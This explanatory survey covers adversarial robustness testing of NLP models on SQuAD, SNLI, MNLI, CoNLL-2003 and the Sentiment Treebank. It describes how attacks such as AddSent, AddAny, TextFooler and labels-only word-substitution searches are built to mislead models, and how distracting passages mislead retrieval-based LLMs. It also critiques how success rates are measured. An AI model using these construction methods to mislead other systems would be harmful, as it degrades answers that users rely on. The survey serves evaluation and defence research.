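# Adversarial robustness tests built on SQuAD, SNLI, MNLI, CoNLL-2003 and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

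## What an adversarial test of a language model measures

An adversarial test measures how often a language model still gives correct answers when someone has altered or written its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong but a person would still get right. Ordinary test scores don't measure this kind of failure. A model can do well on a test set by relying on patterns that hold for most of the items, such as words that a question shares with the sentence containing its answer, and an attacker can write inputs in which those patterns lead to the wrong answer.

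Researchers have done much of this work on five English datasets that were built for other purposes. The datasets were published between 2003 and 2018 and cover four tasks.

### The four tasks

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) pairs questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a system must copy the answer from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that Nikola Tesla left Gospić for Prague in January 1880, and the correct answer to the question of which city he moved to that year is "Prague". The exact match score gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer. The F1 score gives partial credit by balancing precision (how much of the system's answer is in the reference answer) against recall (how much of the reference answer is in the system's answer).

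The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and its successor MNLI, which draws on more kinds of text, consist of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The system classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing an instrument", contradicts "The stage is empty" and is neutral towards "The man is famous".

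CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news text for named entity recognition, the task of finding and labelling names. In "Maria Lopez left Siemens for a job in Lima", the system should label Maria Lopez as a person, Siemens as an organisation and Lima as a location. Researchers score the labelled names with F1.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains sentences from film reviews, and its two-label version, SST-2, has only the labels positive and negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a negative review sentence, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

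Most of the older experiments test a fine-tuned encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, which researchers have trained further on one dataset to output its labels. A large language model (LLM) instead receives the task in a prompt and generates its answer as text, usually without training on the dataset.

### Why someone has to check the altered text

Research on adversarial examples first became popular with images. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the introduction to an open-source library of text attacks, shows how adding a little noise to a photograph of a pig makes a classifier label it an airliner. The two pictures look the same to a person, so the correct label is still "pig". A reader can always tell two different texts apart, however, and changing one word can change the correct answer.

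TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's prediction changes. Morris and colleagues found that in one positive film review it had turned "riveting" into "baffling" and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, though many readers would also have judged the altered review negative. An altered input is a valid example only if people still judge the stated label or answer to be correct.

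Whether a word swap preserves the correct label depends on the task as well as on the words. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports a swap of "Congress" for "Senate" in an attack on news classifiers. The story keeps its topic, but a question about which body passed a bill could now have a different answer. Morris and colleagues describe the reverse case, where swapping "wherefore" and "why" preserves the meaning but would change the correct label if the task were to tell Early Modern from Modern English. In name tagging, the labels can stay correct even when the meaning changes a lot, since a sentence about a different person still contains a person's name. But in inference, even a small change in meaning can alter the correct label. For example, if an attack replaces "guitar" with "instrument" in a premise, the hypothesis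 that the man is playing a guitar goes from entailed to neutral.

Attack software usually checks whether a substitution is valid by representing words and sentences as vectors and rejecting the substitution if the vectors are too far apart. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's threshold for word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and added a grammar checker, choosing the thresholds based on human judgements. Against BERT, the attack's success rate fell from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI, with similar falls on three sets of reviews. Part of the fall may be due to valid substitutions that the stricter thresholds rejected. Even so, under the same search, the same kind of model either failed almost completely or was fairly robust, depending on which substitutions the experimenters accepted.

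Newer attacks still produce texts that people often label differently or judge to have changed in meaning. In *LBA* (2026), Guo, Zhong and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label short film reviews altered by five attacks, and the volunteers chose the stated label only 63% to 70% of the time. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that judges found the original meaning preserved in only 7% of a sample from its own attack.

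### Two opposite kinds of error

When someone changes "film" to "films" in the Philip Glass sentence, the BERT classifier in the experiment by Morris and colleagues changes its prediction from negative to positive. This is oversensitivity, in which a model changes its answer although the meaning relevant to the task has not changed. Overstability is the opposite error, in which a model keeps its answer when the meaning has changed, or treats a similar-looking sentence as equivalent. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, illustrate it with two similarly worded sentences that state different facts, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". If someone adds the Tadakatsu sentence to the paragraph, a question-answering model that treats the two as equivalent may answer that Tesla moved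 to Chicago. The first attack on SQuAD worked this way.

A word-substitution attack tests for oversensitivity, so a model that scores well against it may still be badly overstable. In the extreme case, a classifier that returns "positive" for every input never changes its prediction when a word is replaced with a synonym, but it also returns "positive" when a glowing review is rewritten as a harsh one.

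### Three uses of a dataset

An automatic attack can start from an existing dataset. The software takes each test item that the model gets right and searches for an altered version that it gets wrong, so the altered items differ from model to model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts such attacks by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences, and by whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label. If the search finds a valid example, the model has a weakness near that test item. A failed search proves much less, because the software tries only a small part of the possible changes. Certified accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of items for which researchers can prove, or show with stated confidence, that no allowed alteration changes the model's correct prediction.

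Researchers can also use a dataset as the source of a challenge set, a fixed test written to expose one known weakness. All models answer the same items, so their scores are comparable, and a low score points to a specific fault. A high score, however, is evidence only about the weakness being tested. A published set can also end up in the training data of later models, and this contamination makes a high score hard to interpret.

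A fixed test set made from the output of an automatic attack is biased against the model that was attacked, as an experiment by Jia and Liang shows. They added strings of unrelated words to SQuAD paragraphs, choosing the words to mislead one particular model, and its F1 fell from 71.4 to 7.6. Three other models scored between 54.1 and 60.9 on the same paragraphs. Anyone who compared the four models on those paragraphs would have ranked the targeted model far below the others, although each of the others did about as badly when the attack targeted it directly.

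In the remaining use, people write new items in the same form as the dataset's, aiming to make a system fail. Jia and Liang mention an early effort, the Build It, Break It shared task of 2017, which invited researchers to design pairs of nearly identical sentences that would fool sentiment and semantic-role systems. Human writers can find failures that no substitution rule would produce, and they can make each item read naturally. The items that succeed show what kinds of failures exist, but not how often the system errs in ordinary use, because the writers were looking for errors. If the writers keep only the items that one system gets wrong, that system scores low on the collection because of how the items were selected.

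### What the attacker can see

Results also depend on how much information about the model the attack uses. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes four levels of access:

- Gradients. The attacker has the model itself and can calculate which change to the input would increase its error most. HotFlip, which *destroR* (2025) cites as an example, chooses character and word changes this way.
- Probabilities. The attacker submits texts and gets back the model's confidence in each label. TextFooler uses these figures to find the words that matter most, by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the confidence in the correct label falls.
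- Labels only. The attacker learns the chosen label and nothing else.
- Nothing. A blind attacker prepares the altered text without consulting the model.

Each call to the model during the search is a query, and queries cost money and may attract attention. According to Guo and colleagues, most commercial interfaces do not return confidence scores, so the labels-only case is the realistic one for an outsider. Labels-only attacks typically start by swapping words at random until the label changes. They then restore original words, or try closer synonyms, as long as the label stays wrong.

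The figures that Guo and colleagues report for BERT on short film reviews show that an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the query limit and the amount of text changed. Against the same model, TextFooler succeeded on 14% of its attempts with 50 queries per review, 52% with 100 and 73% with 150. Labels-only attacks had less information but reached 91% with 50 queries. They changed between 14% and 31% of the words on average, against 11% in TextFooler's far fewer successes.

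### The three rates

Suppose a test has N items. The model gets C of them right before the attack, and the attack turns B of those C wrong. Then:

clean accuracy = C / N

accuracy under attack = (C − B) / N

attack success rate = B / C

Some papers call accuracy under attack "post-attack accuracy" or "robust accuracy." Attack software skips items that the model already gets wrong, so the success rate is calculated over only the items the model first got right, while clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are calculated over all items. Accuracy under attack therefore equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate.

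If a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right before an attack and 180 after it, its accuracy under attack is 18%. The attack has turned 720 of the 900 correct answers wrong, so its success rate is 80%. The TextAttack introduction reports a real case with similar proportions, in which an older neural network classified 200 film reviews. The network got 157 right before the attack and 29 after it, which gives a clean accuracy of 78.5%, an accuracy under attack of 14.5% and a success rate of 81.5%.

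The table sets the invented model beside two others, on a test with two equally common labels.

| Model | Right before | Turned wrong | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier | 900 | 720 | 90% | 18% | 80% |
| Classifier that guesses | 500 | 400 | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Classifier that always returns "positive" | 500 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

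By success rate alone, the good classifier is no better than the guesser, and the constant classifier is perfect. The constant classifier also has the highest accuracy under attack. Only the clean accuracy column shows that the guesser and the constant classifier have not learned the task.

Papers also calculate the success rate in different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which deals with prompts that get LLMs to produce harmful output, finds that the meaning of "success rate" varies across studies and even within them. If one success in any number of attempts counts, an experimenter can raise the rate by making more attempts.

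### A perfect score from seven items

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, a success rate of 93.75%. Another word-substitution attack, BERTAttack, had a success rate of 0% against RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which kept its full accuracy. The counts behind these percentages do not support the paper's description of RoBERTa's resilience as exceptional.

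BERT classified 48 of 100 items correctly, and TextFooler made it misclassify 45 of those 48. This measures the attack's success rate on this model fairly precisely, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 98%. But the paper lists SST-2 as BERT's dataset, and SST-2 has two labels, so 48% accuracy is about what random guessing would achieve. The paper describes its models as pretrained, so one possible explanation is that this BERT was never trained to classify sentiment. Whatever the reason, the model showed no sign of being able to do the task before the attack, so its fall to 3% accuracy is little evidence of how TextFooler would affect a BERT that can.

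RoBERTa was tested on 20 items. It got 13 wrong before any attack, for a clean accuracy of 35%, so BERTAttack had only seven correct answers to attack. It failed on all seven. If the attack's true success rate were p, the chance of seven failures would be (1 − p)⁷, which falls to 5% when p is 34.8%. At the one-sided 95% level, the result is therefore compatible with an attack that succeeds about a third of the time.

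The textbook error bar shows no uncertainty when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, even in a small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that its width is zero in these cases, because the formula multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The 95% Wilson interval for zero out of seven runs from 0% to 35%.

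A larger sample would not have made the two models comparable, because they were tested with different attacks and, according to the paper, on different datasets (SST-2 for BERT and a later version of SQuAD for RoBERTa). The dataset description is itself uncertain, because RoBERTa's inputs averaged 8.7 words, far too few for a Wikipedia paragraph. A summary table also gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20% instead of 35%. The paper has two definitions of the success rate, one as a share of all test items and the other as a share of the items first answered correctly. Under the first definition, BERT's 93.75% would be 45%.

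In a closer comparison from the same summary table, BERTAttack succeeded on all seven items it tried against BERT and none of the seven it tried against RoBERTa. If the two models were equally easy to attack, this result would have about a 1 in 3,400 chance of occurring, so something probably differed between the two runs, though not necessarily the models' robustness. If RoBERTa gave every input the same label, and seven of the 20 items carried that label, it would also have scored 35%, and no attack could have changed its predictions.

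An attack has to fail on 59 correctly answered items in a row to put the upper bound on its success rate below 5%. Getting that many correct answers takes a test of about 66 items if the model's clean accuracy is 90%, and about 169 if it is 35%.

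## SQuAD and misleading added sentences

SQuAD 1.1, the first version of the dataset to be attacked, contains 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. To create the questions, one crowdworker read a paragraph, asked up to five questions about it and marked the answers. Other workers then answered the same questions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues later copied this procedure for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). The F1 score compares a system's answer with each reference answer and keeps the best match, ignoring punctuation and articles.

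*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported an F1 of 51.0 for its logistic regression model and 86.8 for people. By 2017 the best system had reached 84.7, and the usual estimate for people was 91.2. SQuAD's test set is private, so researchers who want to alter the items use the development set, which has 10,570 questions with public answers.

Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of the paragraph, leaving its original text, the question and the answer unchanged. The answer stays correct as long as the new sentence does not contradict it, which is easier to check than whether a reworded text keeps its meaning. Because SQuAD answers are spans of the paragraph, the added sentence also gives a system new spans to wrongly choose. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) traces this weakness to the fact that every SQuAD 1.1 question has an answer in its paragraph.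 A system can therefore score well by picking the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it.

### How AddSent writes a false sentence

AddSent, Jia and Liang's main attack, builds its misleading sentence from the question. Their example starts from "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The software alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and names and numbers with a nearby word in a vector space. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so the question now asks which NBC division handles foreign television distribution. If the software finds nothing to replace, it leaves the paragraph unaltered.
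2. It chooses a false answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang wrote one false answer for each of 26 types. The correct answer in the example is a proper noun that the software could not classify further, and the false answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. It combines the altered question and the false answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
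4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The finished sentence is about NBC and foreign distribution, so it doesn't change the answer to the question about ABC. The procedure yields up to five approved sentences per question. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This requires only the model's answers to a handful of queries. If the workers approve no sentence, the question stays in the test unchanged.

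AddOneSent is the same attack without access to the model. It adds one of the approved sentences at random, so the altered paragraphs are the same for every model.

AddAny appends ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 common English words and improves them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected F1. Calculating expected F1 requires the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. For a ten-word question, each round takes about 300 queries per string. If three rounds do not succeed, AddAny starts four more strings and searches for another three rounds. The resulting strings are gibberish full of words from the question. Each is made for one question and one model, whereas the universal triggers of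 later attacks use the same words for every input.

### The results of 2017

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions at random from the development set. They developed the attacks on four models, the single and ensemble versions of Match-LSTM and BiDAF, two neural networks that predate BERT. They then ran AddSent on twelve other published models. The table gives F1 scores. The average for AddOneSent is calculated from the paper's scores for the sixteen models.

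| | Unaltered | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 2.7 |
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | not run |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | not run |

AddSent more than halved the average F1 of the sixteen models, and AddAny lowered the average of the four main models to 6.7. Two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, at 46.6 and 46.2, although several other models matched or beat them on the unaltered questions. A variant of AddAny that excluded words from the question, except common ones, still lowered the average of the four main models from 75.7 to 46.1, so words shared with the question cannot explain all of the failures.

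People also did worse under AddSent, by 13.1 points, but much of this fall comes from how the attack chooses its sentences. Three crowdworkers answered each version of a question, and the majority answer counted. AddSent then kept the worst result from up to five versions. People make occasional mistakes whatever they read, and more versions give them more chances to do so. If a group of readers had a 5% chance of an error on each version, independently of the added sentence, the chance of at least one error in five versions would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because it uses only one version per question. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost almost 29.

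When AddSent caused one of the four main models to change a right answer to a wrong one, the model took the wrong answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. The figure for people was 27.3%. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had misled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one could be taken as an answer to the question, because the software had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

The models were more likely to withstand the attack when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. For the BiDAF ensemble, a run of four words from the question appeared in that paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where the ensemble stayed right, against 21.0% of the cases where it went wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, so the sentence it makes shares few words with a short question but most of the words of a long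 one. One would expect both patterns from a system that chooses its answer largely by matching words.

### Transfer between models

AddSent sentences chosen to mislead one model also misled the others. Each of the four main models scored lower on sentences chosen for any of the other three than on the sentences AddOneSent picks at random. The Match-LSTM ensemble, for example, scored 41.8 on random sentences, 33.4 on those chosen for the single Match-LSTM and 29.4 on those chosen for the ensemble. Some of the false sentences are therefore harder than others for all four models.

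AddAny strings transferred less well between models, as the earlier single Match-LSTM example showed. The clearest exception was BiDAF, where strings made for the ensemble reduced the single model's F1 to 25.0. A fixed test set made from AddSent is therefore less biased against the model used to build it than one made from AddAny, though some bias remains.

### Retraining on the attack

Jia and Liang tried an obvious remedy, which is to train a model on paragraphs with false sentences in them. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on the SQuAD training set, leaving out the crowdworkers because of the cost. They then trained a BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and a second one on the original examples alone for comparison.

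On unaltered questions, the two models had almost the same F1: 75.8 after ordinary training and 75.1 after training on the attack. Under AddSent, the model with ordinary training scored 34.8 and the one trained on the attack scored 70.4. Judged by these figures alone, retraining would seem to have almost solved the problem.

Jia and Liang then changed the attack in two ways. They used a new list of false answers, in which the person was "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean", and they put the false sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. These changes would make little difference to a reader who understood the text. On this variant the ordinary model scored 34.3 and the retrained model 39.2, so retraining gained only 4.9 points, compared with 35.6 under AddSent. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the familiar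 false answers. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which of these learned behaviors mattered more.

Later researchers tried to make the training sentences less predictable. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) mention one such attempt, AddSent-Diverse, which generates more varied false sentences. They also note that existing remedies reduce either overstability or oversensitivity but not both. To test for both, they compiled 23,603 items, of which 8,032 came from AddSent and SQuAD 2.0 and 5,590 had synonyms in place of the original words.

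### A near-perfect score in 2026

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report far better results with a newer encoder, ELECTRA-base. After ordinary training on SQuAD, it had an exact match score of 85.46 on the unaltered development set and 68.90 on AddSent. After training on a mixture of about 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent items, it scored 89.97 on the development set and 88.43 on AddSent.

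They then added a second training objective. Software marked the names, dates and numbers in each paragraph, and the training rewarded the model for ranking the correct answer above wrong ones of the same type, such as another year when the question asked for a year. This brought the scores to 90.73 on unaltered questions and 89.89 on attacked ones, reducing the gap from 16.56 points to 0.84.

How strongly this result supports robustness depends on how the training items differ from the test items. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh do not explain how they separated the two, but their figures allow a partial reconstruction. One breakdown of the errors covers 3,560 AddSent items. The larger of two training sets contains 2,495 adversarial items, 715 of them newly generated, which leaves 1,780 from AddSent (given elsewhere in the paper as 1,779), exactly half of 3,560. All fourteen AddSent scores reported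 for models trained on such mixtures also correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780. For example, 89.89% is 1,600 out of 1,780. Fewer than one in five percentages with two decimal places would fit by chance, so they very probably trained on one half of the AddSent items and tested on the other.

AddSent started from 1,000 questions, so its 3,560 items include three or four versions of a typical question. If the split was random, most test items had a counterpart in the training data with the same paragraph, question and correct answer. Splitting by question would have removed these counterparts, but different questions about the same paragraph could still have ended up on both sides. Some overlap is therefore likely, though the paper doesn't confirm it. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,780 gives the starting score of 68.90, but 2,453 out of 3,560 does, so the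 scores before and after training probably come from different sets of items.

A similar doubt applies to the scores on unaltered questions. The paper lists 10,570 SQuAD examples in its training mixture, exactly the number in the development set it uses for its clean scores. If these are the same questions, the rise from 85.46 to 90.73 is unsurprising. However, a smaller ELECTRA model lost 15 points on the development set after similar training, which would be odd if it had just been trained on those questions. Miller and colleagues found that development and test scores closely matched for all but three of the models they compared, and the developers of those three had trained them on the development set.

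The scores also measure something different from the 2017 scores. The breakdown into 3,560 items indicates that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh scored each version of a question separately, while the original AddSent counts only the version the model answers worst. A model that gets three of four versions of every question right scores 75% under the first method and zero under the second. The 2017 figures are also F1 scores, while these are exact match scores.

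Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test their model on a changed attack. They cite the rise from 34.8 to 70.4 as an earlier result, but they did not repeat the test in which the retrained BiDAF fell to 39.2, and they leave AddOneSent, SQuAD 2.0 and questions written by people to future work. The score of 89.89 is good evidence that ELECTRA-base can learn to answer AddSent items after training on many similar ones. It is unknown whether the model would do as well with new false answers at the start of the paragraph.

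### Questions that have no answer

SQuAD 2.0 tests for a similar failure by changing the question instead of the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that the SQuAD paragraphs do not answer, and mixed them with the existing questions. A system has to answer the existing questions and abstain on the new ones. The workers had the answerable questions as examples, and each new question had to refer to things in the paragraph and have a plausible wrong answer there. One paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A new question asks for the treaty's name, and a system that looks for the nearest suitable name will return the Act.

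The best of three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested on the new dataset had an F1 of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. Nearly half of the test questions have no answer, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9, and the best system was closer to this than to the human score. For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the workers had marked.

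Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared the new questions with unanswerable ones generated by software. One kind came from rules that swap names, numbers and antonyms, much like the first step of AddSent. The best system scored 89.6 on a development set containing these questions and 67.6 on the one with questions written by people. Each time, it had trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on, so the software-generated ones were much easier to learn to recognise. In a sample of 100 questions written by people, only about half relied on a negation, an antonym or a swapped name or number. The rest included questions with conditions that the paragraph never meets and questions about facts it leaves out.

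That sample also contained seven questions that the paragraph did answer, so a few of the errors counted against a system are errors in the dataset. A good score on SQuAD 2.0 doesn't guarantee resistance to AddSent, where a system should answer the question and ignore the false sentence. A system that abstains whenever a paragraph contains similar but conflicting details could do well on the unanswerable questions but badly on AddSent.

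### Questions written to beat a model

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) built AdversarialQA, described in *Beat the AI*, by showing crowdworkers a paragraph and asking them to write a question that a model would get wrong. The worker marked the correct answer and the model predicted one. If the two overlapped with an F1 of more than 40%, the worker had to try again. The researchers did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on SQuAD, and collected 12,000 questions against each. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of their attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

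A model may get a question wrong because the question is bad. Bartolo and colleagues therefore had three more people answer each question in the development and test sets, and discarded the questions for which none of the three gave the marked answer. This removed between 12% and 17% of the questions. The table shows F1 on the remaining test questions for copies of the three models newly trained on SQuAD alone, and for non-experts.

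| | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa scores almost eight points higher than BERT on the set written against BERT, but about two points lower on the set written against RoBERTa. Part of each low score therefore comes from which model the questions were written against. The three models that the workers faced had exact match scores of zero on their own sets by design. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same models on the same data with a different random starting point, BERT answered 18.9% of the test questions written against it exactly right, RoBERTa 16.1% and BiDAF 11.6%. The original copies had failed on these questions because of weaknesses that the retrained copies did not share.

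However, most of the difficulty was more general. Even after training on SQuAD and all three new sets together, RoBERTa scored 52.7 on the questions written against it, 21 points below people. Compared with SQuAD's questions, the new ones share fewer words with their paragraphs and more often require the reader to combine several facts or make a comparison.

Unlike the 2017 retraining, training on these questions also helped on questions written to fool other models. RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the set written against it after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. It scored 39.9 after training on 10,000 questions written against the much weaker BiDAF, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached with questions written against RoBERTa itself. The training probably transferred better because people make questions hard in many ways, while AddSent uses only one. The same change in training data also helped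 on other researchers' questions. It raised RoBERTa's F1 from 39.4 to 55.4 on span questions from DROP, a dataset whose writers also worked against BiDAF, and from 62.8 to 66.9 on NaturalQuestions, which was collected without an opposing model. The paper reports no scores on AddSent.

Bartolo and colleagues warn that a question set collected with a weak model may soon stop being a challenge. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, only about four points below people.

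### Text that nobody altered

A model may also fail on SQuAD-style questions because the kind of text is unfamiliar, even if nobody tried to mislead it. To measure this separately, Miller and colleagues repeated the SQuAD procedure on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of household goods, with the same instructions and similar workers. They then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new test sets.

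On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems' average F1 fell by only 1.5 points, so years of competition on the same test set had not led to noticeable overfitting. The systems lost 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on the Reddit posts and 17.4 on the Amazon reviews. Human answerers, who were students and postdocs among the paper's authors, lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the same three sets. Differences in answer types, sentence structure and required reasoning explained little of the systems' losses.

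When the text changed from encyclopedia articles to product reviews, with no adversary, the systems' scores fell by an amount more than half the size of the drop AddOneSent had caused in the older models in 2017. So a low score on unfamiliar text with a false sentence in it can't be attributed to the sentence alone. Researchers also need the score on the same text without the sentence.

Miller and colleagues also ran their systems on AddSent and AddOneSent. Systems with a higher F1 on SQuAD generally did better under attack, gaining about 1.5 points under AddSent for each additional point on SQuAD. This suggests that much of the progress since 2017 came from better models in general and required no special defence. But ordinary SQuAD scores predicted performance under attack less well than performance on new, unaltered text. They explained 73% of the variation between systems under AddSent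 and 79% under AddOneSent, compared with about 90% or more on each of the new test sets. Two systems with the same ordinary score could therefore differ considerably under attack.

### Language models and distracting passages

LLMs often face a problem like AddSent in practice. Many applications retrieve several passages from a collection of documents for the model to answer from, and some of these may be wrong or about something else. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) tests this case with three kinds of distracting document. A conflicting document replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, for example by calling Taipei 101 the tallest building in the world. A negated document says that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest. An adversarial document changes both the answer and its context, so it is about a different subject and does not contradict the truth.

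Only the adversarial kind would pass AddSent's check for contradictions, and even there the correct behaviour differs between the two tests. Won and colleagues want the system to reject any set of passages that contains a distracting document, even if another passage has the right answer. A model that ignores the distraction and answers correctly is therefore right on AddSent but wrong on their test.

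Their own system first uses a small classifier to look for distracting documents, then passes the remaining sets to Llama 3, an LLM with eight billion parameters that they trained to answer or abstain. They report that this raises accuracy by up to 69.4 percentage points over LLMs without such training. A large part of that gain may come from teaching the system when to abstain, which an untrained model is less likely to do. The figure cannot be compared with the 36.4 from 2017 or the 89.89 from 2026, and the test does not use SQuAD questions.

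LLM answers are also harder to score, because an LLM writes its own answer and may add a unit or a few words of explanation, while a fine-tuned encoder copies a span from the paragraph. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight LLMs answer questions from four datasets similar to SQuAD, and people judged a sample of 1,288 answers. Exact match correlated with these judgements at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while the best LLM judge reached 0.85. For example, exact match marked "93.5%" wrong where the reference answer was "93.5". On one dataset, Llama 3.1 70B scored 61.0 on exact match, but the best LLM judge accepted 89.7% of its answers.

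The models in that experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions about answer format more closely. Still, a low exact match score on AddSent would not distinguish an LLM that was misled by false sentences from one that phrased correct answers differently. Comparing scores on attacked and unaltered questions removes part of the problem, but only if the added sentence does not also change how the model phrases its answers. Contamination could raise the scores, since the SQuAD development set and its answers have long been public, and Jia and Liang released their data in 2017. The retraining experiment suggests checking for this with new added sentences that use different false answers and appear in a different position. If an LLM does well on the published AddSent sentences but much worse on the new ones, it has probably learned the test items or their pattern.

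## The Stanford Sentiment Treebank and word substitution

The attacks on SQuAD added text to the original paragraph without changing its existing words. Attacks on sentiment classifiers usually change words in the text, and researchers have tested many of them on short film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a common source of these reviews, is older than most of this research and was built for a different purpose.

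In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), Socher, Perelygin and colleagues wanted to train models that work out the sentiment of a sentence from its parts. Accuracy on single sentences had not exceeded 80% for several years, and most classifiers ignored word order, which made them poor at negation. The researchers started from 10,662 Rotten Tomatoes review excerpts that Pang and Lee had published in 2005. A parser split about 1,100 of the excerpts into several sentences, bringing the total to 11,855. It also divided each sentence into nested phrases, such as "a clever script" and "lazy acting" in "a clever script ruined by lazy acting".

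Three crowdworkers then rated each of the 215,154 phrases on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that the surrounding text would not influence them. Because most ratings fell on five positions of the slider, Socher and colleagues used five classes.

### Versions of the dataset

Papers use several versions of these reviews, sometimes under the same name. The table also includes IMDB, a separate collection of much longer film reviews.

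| Name | Texts | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | Treebank sentences | Five, including neutral | 8,544 for training, 1,101 for development, 2,210 for testing |
| SST-2, original | The same sentences without the neutral ones | Two | 6,920, 872 and 1,821 |
| SST-2, GLUE version | Phrases as well as sentences for training | Two | About 67,000 for training |
| MR | Pang and Lee's excerpts, about 20 words each | Two | 10,662 |
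| IMDB | Whole reviews, about 215 words each | Two | 25,000 for training, 25,000 for testing |

GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, includes a version of SST-2 with almost ten times as many labelled training items as the original, many of them only a few words long. Two papers' results for "BERT on SST-2" may therefore come from attacks on quite different models.

MR (for "movie review") and the treebank contain largely the same text, so the training data from one may include test sentences from the other. An MR label reflects the reviewer's verdict on the film in the full review, while a treebank label comes from people who read only the sentence or phrase. Those readers rated 2,242 of the 11,855 sentences (about 19%) neutral, although the excerpts they came from all have a positive or negative label in MR. Some MR labels are therefore hard to guess from the excerpt, even before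 an attack. This may explain part of the low agreement that Guo and colleagues found when volunteers labelled attacked reviews.

### Why short reviews became a common target

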